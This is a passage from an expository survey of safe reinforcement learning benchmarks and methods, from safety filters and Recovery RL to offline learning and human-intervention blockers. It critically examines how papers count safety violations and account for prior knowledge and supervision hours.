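Comparing such methods with ordinary learners requires a benchmark that can give a model to some and withhold it from others. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built one, *safe-control-gym*, whose simulated tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor along a path in a vertical plane. It can give a controller the equations of motion and the constraints, and researchers can deliberately make the equations wrong.

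| Method | Knowledge before training |
|---|---|
| LQR, a standard controller computed from a linear model | Equations with correct parameters; a second version has parameters overestimated by 150% |
| GP-MPC, which plans ahead and learns to correct its model | The overestimated equations and the constraints |
| Learning-based barrier filter | The overestimated equations, the constraints and a function that marks out a safe region |
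| PPO with a safety layer | No equations; networks trained beforehand to predict the constraints |
| PPO and SAC, another common learning algorithm | None |

Before it had learned anything, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the prior model, even though its parameters were far off. On the cart, GP-MPC closely matched an LQR controller that was given the correct parameters, so it had learned to compensate for the errors in its own.

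They also measured the fraction of time each method spent violating constraints on the cart. GP-MPC and the barrier filter needed much less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce it. After training, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well, so the methods with a model are clearly ahead only if the comparison counts violations during training. Plain PPO also improved but did not catch up with GP-MPC or the barrier filter.

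Yuan and colleagues then changed the length of the pole, so neither the prior model nor the learned policies still fit the system. The performance of LQR and GP-MPC seemed to drop less than that of the model-free learners. This advantage disappeared when the disturbance was random noise in the control force. These tests vary how wrong the model is, but the comparison of violations uses one fixed set of overestimated parameters.

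### Three filters with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They computed one safe set for each task from the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance, and gave it to every filter. They ran each filter with five learning algorithms and ten seeds. They also ran the same algorithms without a filter, and therefore without the safe set.

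The table shows the quadrotor results for four of the algorithms in 30 test episodes after training. Rewards closer to zero are better. Every filtered version had a violation rate of 0.00.

| Algorithm | No filter: reward | No filter: violation rate | Random replacement: reward | Actions replaced | Projection: reward | Actions projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
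| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

This comparison is fair between filters because they all used the same knowledge. Replacement earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms. Projection tends to push actions to the edge of the safe set, which leaves fewer safe choices at the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes made its optimization problem unsolvable. Masking did best with TD3 and poorly with continuous PPO, partly because the version for continuous actions can represent only box-shaped sets of safe actions.

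The comparison with unfiltered learners is much less informative. The quadrotor's reward depends on distance from a target and on control effort, with no penalty for a violation, so these learners were trained to avoid violations only insofar as violations lowered that reward. Still, unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations in the test episodes and matched the best reward of any filtered version of the same algorithm. On the pendulum, none of the unfiltered algorithms had violations in the final test. They did during training, when the filters reduced violations on both tasks.

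The last column also shows that a trained agent may still depend on its filter. SAC with projection had no violations, but the filter changed half of its actions. Subtracting a penalty from the reward at each intervention reduced this dependence in several cases. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the share of replaced actions fell from 23% to 10%, and the reward rose from −0.39 to −0.28.

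### A test for unsafe states

A designer who doesn't know the equations of motion may still be able to recognize a safety violation, such as a robot falling over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the agent a function that reports whether a state is unsafe. Unlike an ordinary cost signal, this function also works on simulated states. The agent learns a model from its own experience, simulates ten steps ahead and applies the function to the simulated states, so it can learn from simulated falls.

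The function does not detect states from which a violation is merely unavoidable, such as the car 20 meters from the wall. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation always follows within $H^*$ steps of entering such a state. In their theoretical setup, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. At worst, staying safe earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Safety is therefore always the better choice if

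$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$, any $C$ above about 0.11 is enough. If a violation can take 100 steps to occur, $C$ must exceed 1.7.

The guarantee extends to a learned model if the model's range of predictions always includes the true next state and the agent plans for the worst prediction. It does not cover the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested, which averages the predictions because planning for the worst one seemed to discourage exploration too much.

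On four simulated walking and running robots, with five seeds each, the method earned similar or higher returns than four model-free safe RL methods, with a fraction of the violations. A control with a learned model but no penalty for unsafe states learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the model alone did not explain the improvement in safety. The model-free methods could learn about danger only from real experience. In the new method, simulated transitions made up 90% of each training batch, and the function checked each of them without risk. That function should count as prior knowledge when comparing supervision, even though it took little effort to write.

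### A safe backup controller

A controller that is safe but performs poorly can also be a starting point. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses one to collect 8,000 steps of data for each task, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second. Five neural networks are trained on this data to predict the system's motion. A filter then accepts a plan only if all five predict that the system will stay within the constraints, with allowance for uncertainty.

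The safety guarantee depends on the assumptions that the backup controller is safe, that every episode starts where that controller works, that disturbances are bounded, and that the networks' predictions capture the real motion. Gronauer and colleagues call the last assumption very strong because the networks are accurate only near their training data. The filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to 39% on a robot arm. After repeated failures, the filter treats the constraints as penalties, and the guarantee no longer applies.

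The method had significantly fewer violations overall than the five safe RL methods it was compared with, including CPO and a Lagrangian method. Gronauer and colleagues then added equations of motion whose parameters were off by 20%. Violations fell by roughly another factor of ten, reaching zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone, with no loss of reward. The filter and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so this drop measures the value of the extra knowledge.

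Gronauer and colleagues say that designing a backup controller takes only a few attempts, because it just has to hold the system steady in a small region. That may be true of a simulated drone, but on a real one each failed attempt could cause a crash, which should be included in the count.

### A filter from 2026

Newer filters often learn their model from data. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, trained theirs on a million recorded transitions before the counted run began. Their filter uses a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action passes if the predicted next state satisfies

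$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, the agent may use up at most a fifth of its remaining safety margin in one step. The filter subtracts an allowance for the model's uncertainty from the prediction. If no action meets the condition, it permits a small breach and makes that breach costly, so even a perfect model would not guarantee zero violations in every state.

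Someone has to supply the barrier function $h$, which is simple for the speed limits in these experiments but harder with moving obstacles. The recorded data also has to cover the states the agent will visit, and the method assumes that an action's effect on the next state is proportional to the action's size. The competing methods, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, received neither a barrier function nor recorded data. Narava and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because rewards, safety specifications and environments were identical. They left out other methods with hard constraints partly because those typically need known dynamics, a backup policy or human intervention.

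CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots. But these were counted in test episodes after each update, so they exclude violations during exploration, which the filter is supposed to make safe. The baselines also trained with a cost limit of 0, the setting that made Lagrangian methods look useless in the SB-TRPO comparison.

Methods without an explicit model still need assumptions. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a filter that learns its safety check directly and has a mathematical certificate of safety, but leaves extending the certificate to uncertain systems for future work.

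### Is the method with zero violations safer?

When the assumptions hold, the complete system with its filter is safer during training than an agent exploring freely, which is a good reason to use it. However, zero violations are weaker evidence about the learning method, because they follow from the assumptions. Krasowski and colleagues drew their disturbances from the same bounded set they had used to compute the safe set. Their zero violations confirmed that the filters worked as designed, but the experiment did not test what happens when the bound is wrong.

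*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) similarly reports no violations for its filter in any comparison with plain SAC, a Lagrangian version of SAC, or Safe-CEM, which also uses a learned model. Safe-CEM had no violations in some of these comparisons either, which suggests that the model accounts for part of the filter's advantage.

The choice of baseline matters as well. In quadrotor experiments with five trials, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports these violation rates during training:

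| Training method | Violations during training |
|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47.7% ± 14.6 |
| No filter, with a penalty | 14.3% ± 12.8 |
| Filter, weak penalty for corrections | 11.9% ± 10.9 |
| Filter, strong penalty for corrections | 2.7% ± 3.0 |

The best filtered version had about one eighteenth as many violations as a learner that ignored safety, but about one fifth as many as a learner with a penalty. When the penalty for corrections was weak, the filtered version barely differed from the penalized learner.

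The comparison would be fairer if the learner without a filter could also use the model, as a simulator to practice in. The 1,000 seconds of experience that PPO and SAC needed in safe-control-gym would be 17 minutes of dangerous flying on a real quadrotor. The simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so the same practice takes less than two minutes and can't cause any damage. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Krasowski and colleagues included a learner that first practiced in the model their other methods used.

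### Degrading the model

Engineers often have a model of the machine they want to control. The maker of a drone, for example, knows its mass and the strength of its motors, and ignoring this information to make a comparison even would cause crashes. Someone choosing a method for that drone can fairly compare a filter that has a model with a learner that doesn't. The result may not apply to a machine whose behavior is less well understood, such as a robot that handles soft objects.

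An experiment can separate the two cases by increasing the model's error in steps and plotting violations against that error. A learner that never uses the model gives a horizontal line. Suppose this learner has 100 violations, while the filter has none with a perfect model but more than 100 once the parameters are off by 30%. The filter is then safer only if engineers know the parameters more accurately than that. Researchers can report model accuracy as a percent error, along with the hours and test runs needed to achieve it.

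The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the car's true braking strength is 6, a model that puts it at 4 makes the car brake early, while a model that puts it at 8 makes it brake too late and hit the wall. The experiment should also test both a fixed error bound and one that grows with the error. Violations can appear once the true error exceeds the fixed bound. With the growing bound, violations may stay at zero while return falls, because the filter blocks more and more actions until the car hardly moves.

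Existing experiments provide only isolated points on these curves. Gronauer and colleagues tested their filter with no equations and with equations that were 20% off, and Yuan and colleagues compared violations at a single level of error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter's caution as it runs. At each step, the method measures the distance between the state the model predicted and the state inferred from the latest observation, and it makes the filter more cautious as that distance grows. The filter then relies less on a bound fixed in advance, but it reacts only after the model has been wrong at least once. In the car example, one bad prediction about the brakes at 26 meters is enough to cause the crash.

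## Data collected before the count begins

A driving agent with no model of its brakes can still learn about them from recordings of earlier drives. The most useful recordings for learning about safety include some accidents, which someone or something had to cause. Researchers disagree about whether to include those accidents in a method's violation count, and the choice can change how methods rank.

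### Why the recordings need violations

Many methods learn from recordings through a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely a violation is after a given action. Let $c_t$ be 1 if state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let each episode end at its first violation. The critic should then satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

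where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, an action that is certain to lead to a crash in five steps has a risk of $0.8^5\approx0.33$, and one that leads to a crash in six steps has a risk of 0.26.

Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation match on the recorded transitions. If the recordings contain no violations, $c_t$ is always 0, so a critic can satisfy the equation by outputting 0 for every action, which would rate even driving into a wall as safe.

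### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built a method around such a critic. It has two policies. The task policy learns to earn reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy learns to lower the critic's estimate of risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The method works much like a safety filter, except that it learns every part from data. On one navigation task, the threshold was 0.3 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8, so the recovery policy would take over when a crash was certain within five steps.

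When the recovery policy acts, the task policy still trains on the action it proposed, paired with the outcome of the recovery policy's action. It can therefore learn that risky proposals lead to detours. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task.

The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded data, then continue learning. The researchers deliberately caused violations to obtain examples of them. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks where a gripper must lift one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper toward the block and added noise to its movements.

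| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles with a real surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

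The number of separate accidents may be lower, because a robot can touch an obstacle for several steps in a row. Still, the last row describes a real machine that researchers use to test safe RL because its arms are delicate and expensive.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe RL methods. Four of these use a safety critic, and all four received the same recordings. The fifth, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, received none. The score was

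$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1},$$

counted only after the recorded data. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and three times better on the real robot.

The comparison is fair among methods with a critic, since they differ mainly in how they use it, but the size of the advantage depends on the violations left out of the count. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that Recovery RL never violated the constraint during the counted part of Navigation 2, although one entry in their results implies that one version did. Suppose two methods each succeed 300 times on this task, one with no violations and the other with 100. Their scores are 301 and 3.0. If both used the recordings, and the count includes the 778 violations in them, the scores become 0.39 and 0.34, and the first method's advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to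 13%. If the second method is the one with a fixed penalty, which never used the recordings, its score stays at 3.0, well above the first method's 0.39.

Thananjeyan and colleagues leave these violations out of their count. One defense is that the violations were controlled, since a person who steers a robot gently into an obstacle may do less damage than an agent that hits it at full speed. That difference may justify giving recorded violations a lower weight, but not a weight of zero.

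The recordings also strongly affected the result. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did far less harm. Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, about 18 violations were enough.

### Three places to start counting

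Later papers use different rules. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) leaves recorded data out of the count. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts only violations that a method causes during its own training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that cannot use recordings an equal number of uncounted steps.

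| Comparison | Help before the count | Equal for all methods |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and Ma | 40,000 recorded steps for two methods, a safe starting policy for the other three | Neither steps nor violations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 million recorded transitions for some methods, nothing for others | Neither steps nor violations |
| Eisele and colleagues | 30,000 or 4 million steps, either recorded or online | Steps |

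Luo and Ma aimed to eliminate violations during training. Their method, CRABS, starts with a safe but low-reward policy and learns a model of the system from experience. It then learns a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region that, according to the model, the policy will never leave. The agent explores only inside this region, which grows as the model improves. On four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs, while every competing method had many.

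Two of the competitors, Recovery RL and SQRL, which also uses a safety critic, received 40,000 recorded steps. Half came from random actions and half from CRABS's safe starting policy. Luo and Ma call these steps "free" and leave their violations out of the count. The other two competitors, SAC and CPO, started with a safe policy instead. Providing free data favors Recovery RL and SQRL, but they still had far more violations than CRABS, so it does not explain CRABS's lead over them.

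However, CRABS also used data collected before its count began. Luo and Ma obtained its starting policy by training SAC for 100,000 steps, checking the policy every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe version. They don't report how many violations occurred in that run, but a SAC baseline they mention had around 167 despite a strong penalty, so the number is unlikely to be zero. On two of the tasks, CRABS also learned its first model from 500 safe trajectories, which Luo and Ma produced by adding noise to the starting policy. At 1,000 steps each, these trajectories total 500,000 steps, more than 12 times the free data. Luo and Ma don't say whether any noisy attempts failed.

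An engineer who already has a safe controller can accept CRABS's result of zero violations as reported, but one who must first train that controller should expect some violations before CRABS starts.

Zhang and colleagues improve on Recovery RL by detecting dead ends, states in which a violation has become unavoidable. They argue that Recovery RL's critic estimates a state's risk from what a still unskilled agent would do there, and so marks many harmless states as dangerous. Their method, DEA-RRL, estimates the risk under the best possible recovery policy. If the environment is deterministic and a violation always follows within $H$ steps of reaching a dead end, this risk is 0 in every safe state and at least $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H-1}$ in every dead end, so a threshold between the two values separates them. On PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task, DEA-RRL earned a return of 14.1 with 236 violations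 during training, while Recovery RL earned 1.2 with 408 violations.

Half of the recorded data came from a SAC agent in training and half from random actions, which Zhang and colleagues added because the SAC agent's failures tended to resemble one another. They also trained an offline learner, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never acts during training, so they counted zero training violations for it. That zero is a very poor measure of harm, because a run of SAC supplied half of the data, and SAC's own training runs in the same comparison had 12,375 violations on PointGoal1. The finished IQL policy also violated the constraint in 76% of test episodes.

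Eisele and colleagues come closest to equal treatment. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model from recorded data and trains a safety filter inside it. The filter must avoid failures and situations where the model is uncertain. The agent then explores the real environment with this filter in place, and the new data makes the model reliable in more situations, so the next filter can be less strict.

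PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, which learns a filter by trial and error, cannot use recordings. Before counting failures, Eisele and colleagues let them train online for as many steps as the recordings contain. This was 30,000 steps for a task in which a cart carries an upright pole to the end of a track, and 4 million for a simulated walking robot. With ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed on the cart task, and on both tasks it had less than a hundredth as many failures as any other method.

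This rule leaves the baselines' first steps, usually their most dangerous, out of the count, which makes Dyna-SAuR's lead more convincing. But the same number of steps can help methods to very different degrees. The baselines used their steps to learn from scratch, while a stabilizing controller collected Dyna-SAuR's data. On the cart task, this was an LQR controller, so the data reflected some knowledge of the equations of motion. On the walking task, it was a partly trained agent, whose own training does not appear to be included in the 4 million steps.

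The failures in the recordings are also not counted. Eisele and colleagues collected the data without safety constraints, adding noise to the controller's actions and replacing every second action with a random one. If the recorded episodes had the usual limit of 500 steps, the cart task had at least 60 episodes. If only one in ten ended in failure, the recordings would contain at least six failures, compared with at most one in each counted run.

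### Adding the recorded violations back

Zhang and colleagues report enough detail for a rough recalculation. They do not state how many violations their recordings contain, but they kept only the 100 transitions before each one. If the 2 million transitions are what remained after this selection, the recordings contain at least 20,000 violations, but if they were counted before it, the number could be much lower.

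The table compares DEA-RRL with WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and used no previously collected data. In the table, each task is assumed to have had its own dataset of 2 million transitions.

| Task | WCSAC: violations in training | DEA-RRL: violations in training | Recorded violations that would make the totals equal | DEA-RRL total with 20,000 recorded violations |
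|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,453 | 119 | 1,334 | 20,119 |
| DynamicEnv | 1,451 | 86 | 1,365 | 20,086 |
| PointGoal1 | 5,739 | 236 | 5,503 | 20,236 |
| CarGoal1 | 6,199 | 786 | 5,413 | 20,786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 10,825 | 706 | 10,119 | 20,706 |

In the published comparison, WCSAC has 8 to 24 times as many violations as DEA-RRL. With 20,000 recorded violations added, DEA-RRL has more than WCSAC on every task. Far fewer recorded violations would also reverse the ranking. On PointGoal1, one per 363 recorded transitions would be enough. The recordings also add at least 2 million steps to DEA-RRL's sample count, and more if the selection discarded some.

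DEA-RRL still had a higher final return than WCSAC on three of the five tasks, including PointGoal1, where it earned 14.1 against 7.8. If DEA-RRL and Recovery RL used the same recordings, counting the recorded violations would still leave DEA-RRL with 172 fewer violations on that task. However, Recovery RL's total would be less than 1% higher than DEA-RRL's, instead of 73% higher.

### When earlier violations may not matter

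In all four experiments, the researchers produced the data for the purpose, by staging collisions, taking random actions or disturbing a controller. The data could instead come from an existing log, as in the invented comparison. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest reusing a robot's failures on other tasks, and Eisele and colleagues write that logged data from any policy could replace theirs.

An ordinary log might also work less well. Eisele and colleagues explain that the walking robot needed 4 million steps because the data must densely cover its available actions, at least near its starting states. A machine in normal service repeats a few sensible actions and almost never takes a random one. Running Dyna-SAuR on a real service log would show how much of its advantage depends on data that normal operation would not produce.

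Violations in a simulator hurt no one, but this justifies leaving out those that happened before the count began only if the counted training takes place on a real machine. In most of these papers, the counted violations also happened in a simulator, and if those stand for real ones, the earlier ones should too. When the counted training does take place on a real machine, the researcher must still show that the simulator is accurate enough for what was learned there to carry over.

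### Recordings without violations

Offline safe RL trains an agent entirely on recorded data, which can include safety violations. Its benchmarks give every learner the same recordings and then measure reward and cost in test episodes. Since every learner depends on the same past violations, researchers can leave them out when comparing offline learners with each other, but not when comparing an offline learner with one that trains online.

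In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took the recordings for 17 tasks from an existing benchmark, OSRL, deleted all but 100 unsafe samples per task, and trained six existing methods on the safe data. Even a policy that copied the recorded actions exceeded the allowed cost on all 17 tasks. Part of the problem is that safe recordings can include dead ends. If a person stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed without help. Because the data contains no crash, it gives the learner no reason to avoid that state.

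PROCO, the method proposed by Xue and colleagues, makes up for the missing violations with a written safety rule and simulated data. A language model turns a description of the rule into a cost function, which must also label states close to a violation as unsafe. The researchers check this function against the 100 unsafe samples and the safe data, and ask for a new version if it misses a violation or labels too many or too few safe states as unsafe. Like the method of Thomas and colleagues, PROCO then applies the function to states simulated with a learned model, which gives it examples of violations without causing real ones.

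PROCO can be added to existing offline learners. The table shows averages over the 17 tasks, with three seeds. Reward is relative to the range of rewards in the recordings, and a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Learner | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
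| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Safety improves greatly, but reward also falls greatly. The safety standard is looser than it looks, because a cost of 1 on this scale equals 10 units per episode, while the stated goal is no violations.

The experiment shows that a learner can manage with very few recorded violations, but not that anyone can collect suitable data without causing more. The violations deleted from the original recordings had still happened. The remaining data may also include many states that an agent reached on its way to an accident, from which the learner can infer what lies near the edge of the safe region. A cautious operator would reach fewer of these states. Someone could collect similar data by stopping the robot just before a violation, but the hours that person spends watching are also supervision.

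Even the remaining 100 samples seem to matter. When Xue and colleagues removed the checks on the cost function, which rely on both these samples and the safe data, safety became much worse. They did not test removing the samples alone.

### Learning from recorded learning

Algorithm distillation trains a network on recordings of another algorithm's whole learning process, from its first attempts to its final policy. The network learns to predict the next action from everything that came before. On a new task, its weights stay fixed, but it still improves, much as the recorded algorithm did during training, because it takes its own recent successes and failures as input.

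*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies Safe AD, a version of algorithm distillation for tasks with a cost limit. In earlier work, Safe AD had learned from the histories of algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian and performed poorly, with returns that stayed below zero on two running tasks. Kwon and colleagues replaced these histories with those of a purpose-built teacher program that first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit and then switches to an expert policy. The teacher explores more when more of its cost budget remains.

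They also added a correction for use on new tasks, called A-Lag. A second part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent changes its action probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a weight of $\lambda=2$ raises the probability of the lower-cost action to 88%. The weight starts at 0 and changes after each episode in the same way as PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight, while the network stays fixed. A-Lag had a lower average cost per episode than Safe AD in all five test environments and a lower final return in four.

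This is a fair test of the correction, because both versions learned from the same kind of teacher data. However, the costs in the test episodes are only the last part of the total. Before those episodes, Kwon and colleagues trained controllers to reach given positions or hold given speeds, then recorded 32 teacher histories per training task. They deliberately included a weaker expert, which had more violations than the stronger one in every environment.

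Some of these recorded violations are also unavoidable. In the running tasks, the teacher searches until its first violation, which reveals the hidden speed limit. Every history in which it goes on to use its expert therefore contains at least one violation. Removing them, as Xue and colleagues did with their recordings, would remove the event the network is supposed to learn from. A comparison with an agent that learns a single new task from scratch needs both the number of violations in the histories and the number of tasks that will share them.

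## A person who blocks dangerous actions: counting hours

Most of the recordings in the previous section contain examples of danger because real violations occurred. A person can collect similar examples without the damage by watching an agent and blocking each dangerous action just before it happens. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much working time this took in an early experiment with video games and estimated how much harder tasks would need.

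### Watching, imitating and taking over

Their method, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), has three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game while a new agent learns to play it. If the agent proposes an action that the person considers unacceptable, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The game pauses while a neural network, the blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions from the stored frames and actions.
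3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

The blocker scores each action and stops those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold to let through as few dangerous actions as possible, even if the blocker also stopped some harmless ones.

A blocker does the same job as the safety filters described earlier. It needs no equations of motion, but it depends on a person who can recognize every dangerous action in time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a less demanding role, in which a mentor must know a safe action but does not have to recognize every catastrophic one.

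Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games and defined one kind of violation for each.

| Game | Violation | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No violations |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No violations |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without supervision |

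Agents without supervision had more than 10,000 violations in each game. This is unsurprising in Pong, because the ordinary game doesn't penalize moving the paddle to the bottom. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 deaths per frame, but that is still 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

### What the penalty-only agent received

The second baseline's training began with the same phase, in which a person decided what counted as a violation and blocked every one. After that, the agent received penalties for violations, but nothing stopped it from committing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was much larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward and penalty to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh all the other rewards.

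This agent had far fewer violations than the unsupervised one, but its violation rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any game. Both agents benefited from the person's hours, so the gap between them shows only the benefit of continued blocking. To measure the benefit of the hours themselves, the experiment would have needed an agent that received the same penalties from the game's own program, with no human help.

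Saunders and colleagues traced the remaining violations in Pong to forgetting. After the HIRL agent had mastered the game, it still proposed a forbidden move about once in 100 episodes. When they stopped the agent from learning, the rate fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and it reached zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. While the agent was still learning, the probability of a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A blocker therefore has to stay in place after the agent appears to have learned the rule.

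### The labor formula

Suppose a person needs $t$ seconds to judge each frame. The blocker must see $N$ examples of dangerous actions before it can recognize them reliably, and the agent proposes one such action in every $\rho$ frames. The person then has to judge $\rho N$ frames, which takes

$$C=t\times\rho\times N .$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 contained a dangerous action, and the blocker learned from 120 examples. The formula gives

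$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\text{ seconds}\approx4.4\text{ hours},$$

which fits the length of the human phase. The person judged about 20,000 frames, and more than 99% of them required no action. At 0.8 seconds each, the 120 blocks themselves account for only 96 seconds of the 4.4 hours.

The formula also shows that a careful agent is more expensive to supervise. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent proposed a forbidden move only once in roughly 100,000 frames. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

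$$0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6\text{ million seconds}\approx111\text{ days}$$

of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Each example would cost 22 hours instead of a little over two minutes.

A safe starting policy, which helped several methods in earlier sections, would therefore make HIRL's labels much harder to collect. Skipping the blocker could still be unsafe, because an agent that tries one dangerous action in 100,000 frames tries 100 of them in 10 million, and it may be less careful in a new environment.

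Designers can reduce the hours a person spends supervising by placing the agent closer to danger. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the center or on the right. This works only if the designers already know where the danger is and can place the agent there.

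Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, and supposed that walking off a ledge counted as a violation. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years without a break to judge them all. They concluded that HIRL in this form would not scale to such games.

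However, one blocker can serve many agents. The Pong blocker also stopped every violation by agents with different settings, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. If five agents share a blocker, the 4.4 hours come to 53 minutes per agent.

### A verdict that changed after 16 million frames

The Road Runner result in the table comes from an improved blocker. With an earlier version, the death rate was very low at first, apart from a few brief spikes, but after about 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of the unsupervised agent. A test that ended at 10 million frames would have looked like a clear success. Over the whole run, the agent averaged 0.002 deaths per frame, a rate only 2.5 times lower than with no supervision.

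An agent's total deaths can rise quickly. If it died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame for 16 million frames and 0.005 per frame after that, it would die 1,600 times in the first 16 million frames and 5,000 times in the next million.

The length of training also affects how many hours of supervision each prevented violation seems to require. The person leaves after the first phase, so the total hours stay the same however long training lasts. While the blocker works, a longer run lowers the number of hours per prevented violation. But a longer run also gives the agent more time to change its behavior, and a blocker that worked on the agent's early behavior may not work on its later behavior. The improved blocker's lower death rate therefore applies only to the length of training tested.

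Keeping the person watching until the problem appeared would have been impractical, because judging 16 million frames at 0.8 seconds each takes 148 days. In Road Runner, the game records deaths, so researchers could see the failure without anyone watching. On a task where only a person can recognize a violation, the failure might go unnoticed. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further phases as the agent's behavior changes, which would add to the person's hours.

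### Work outside the 4.5 hours

The improvement in Road Runner came from correcting the labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes fixing mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001. They also cleaned up the Space Invaders labels by hand, but don't say how long that took.

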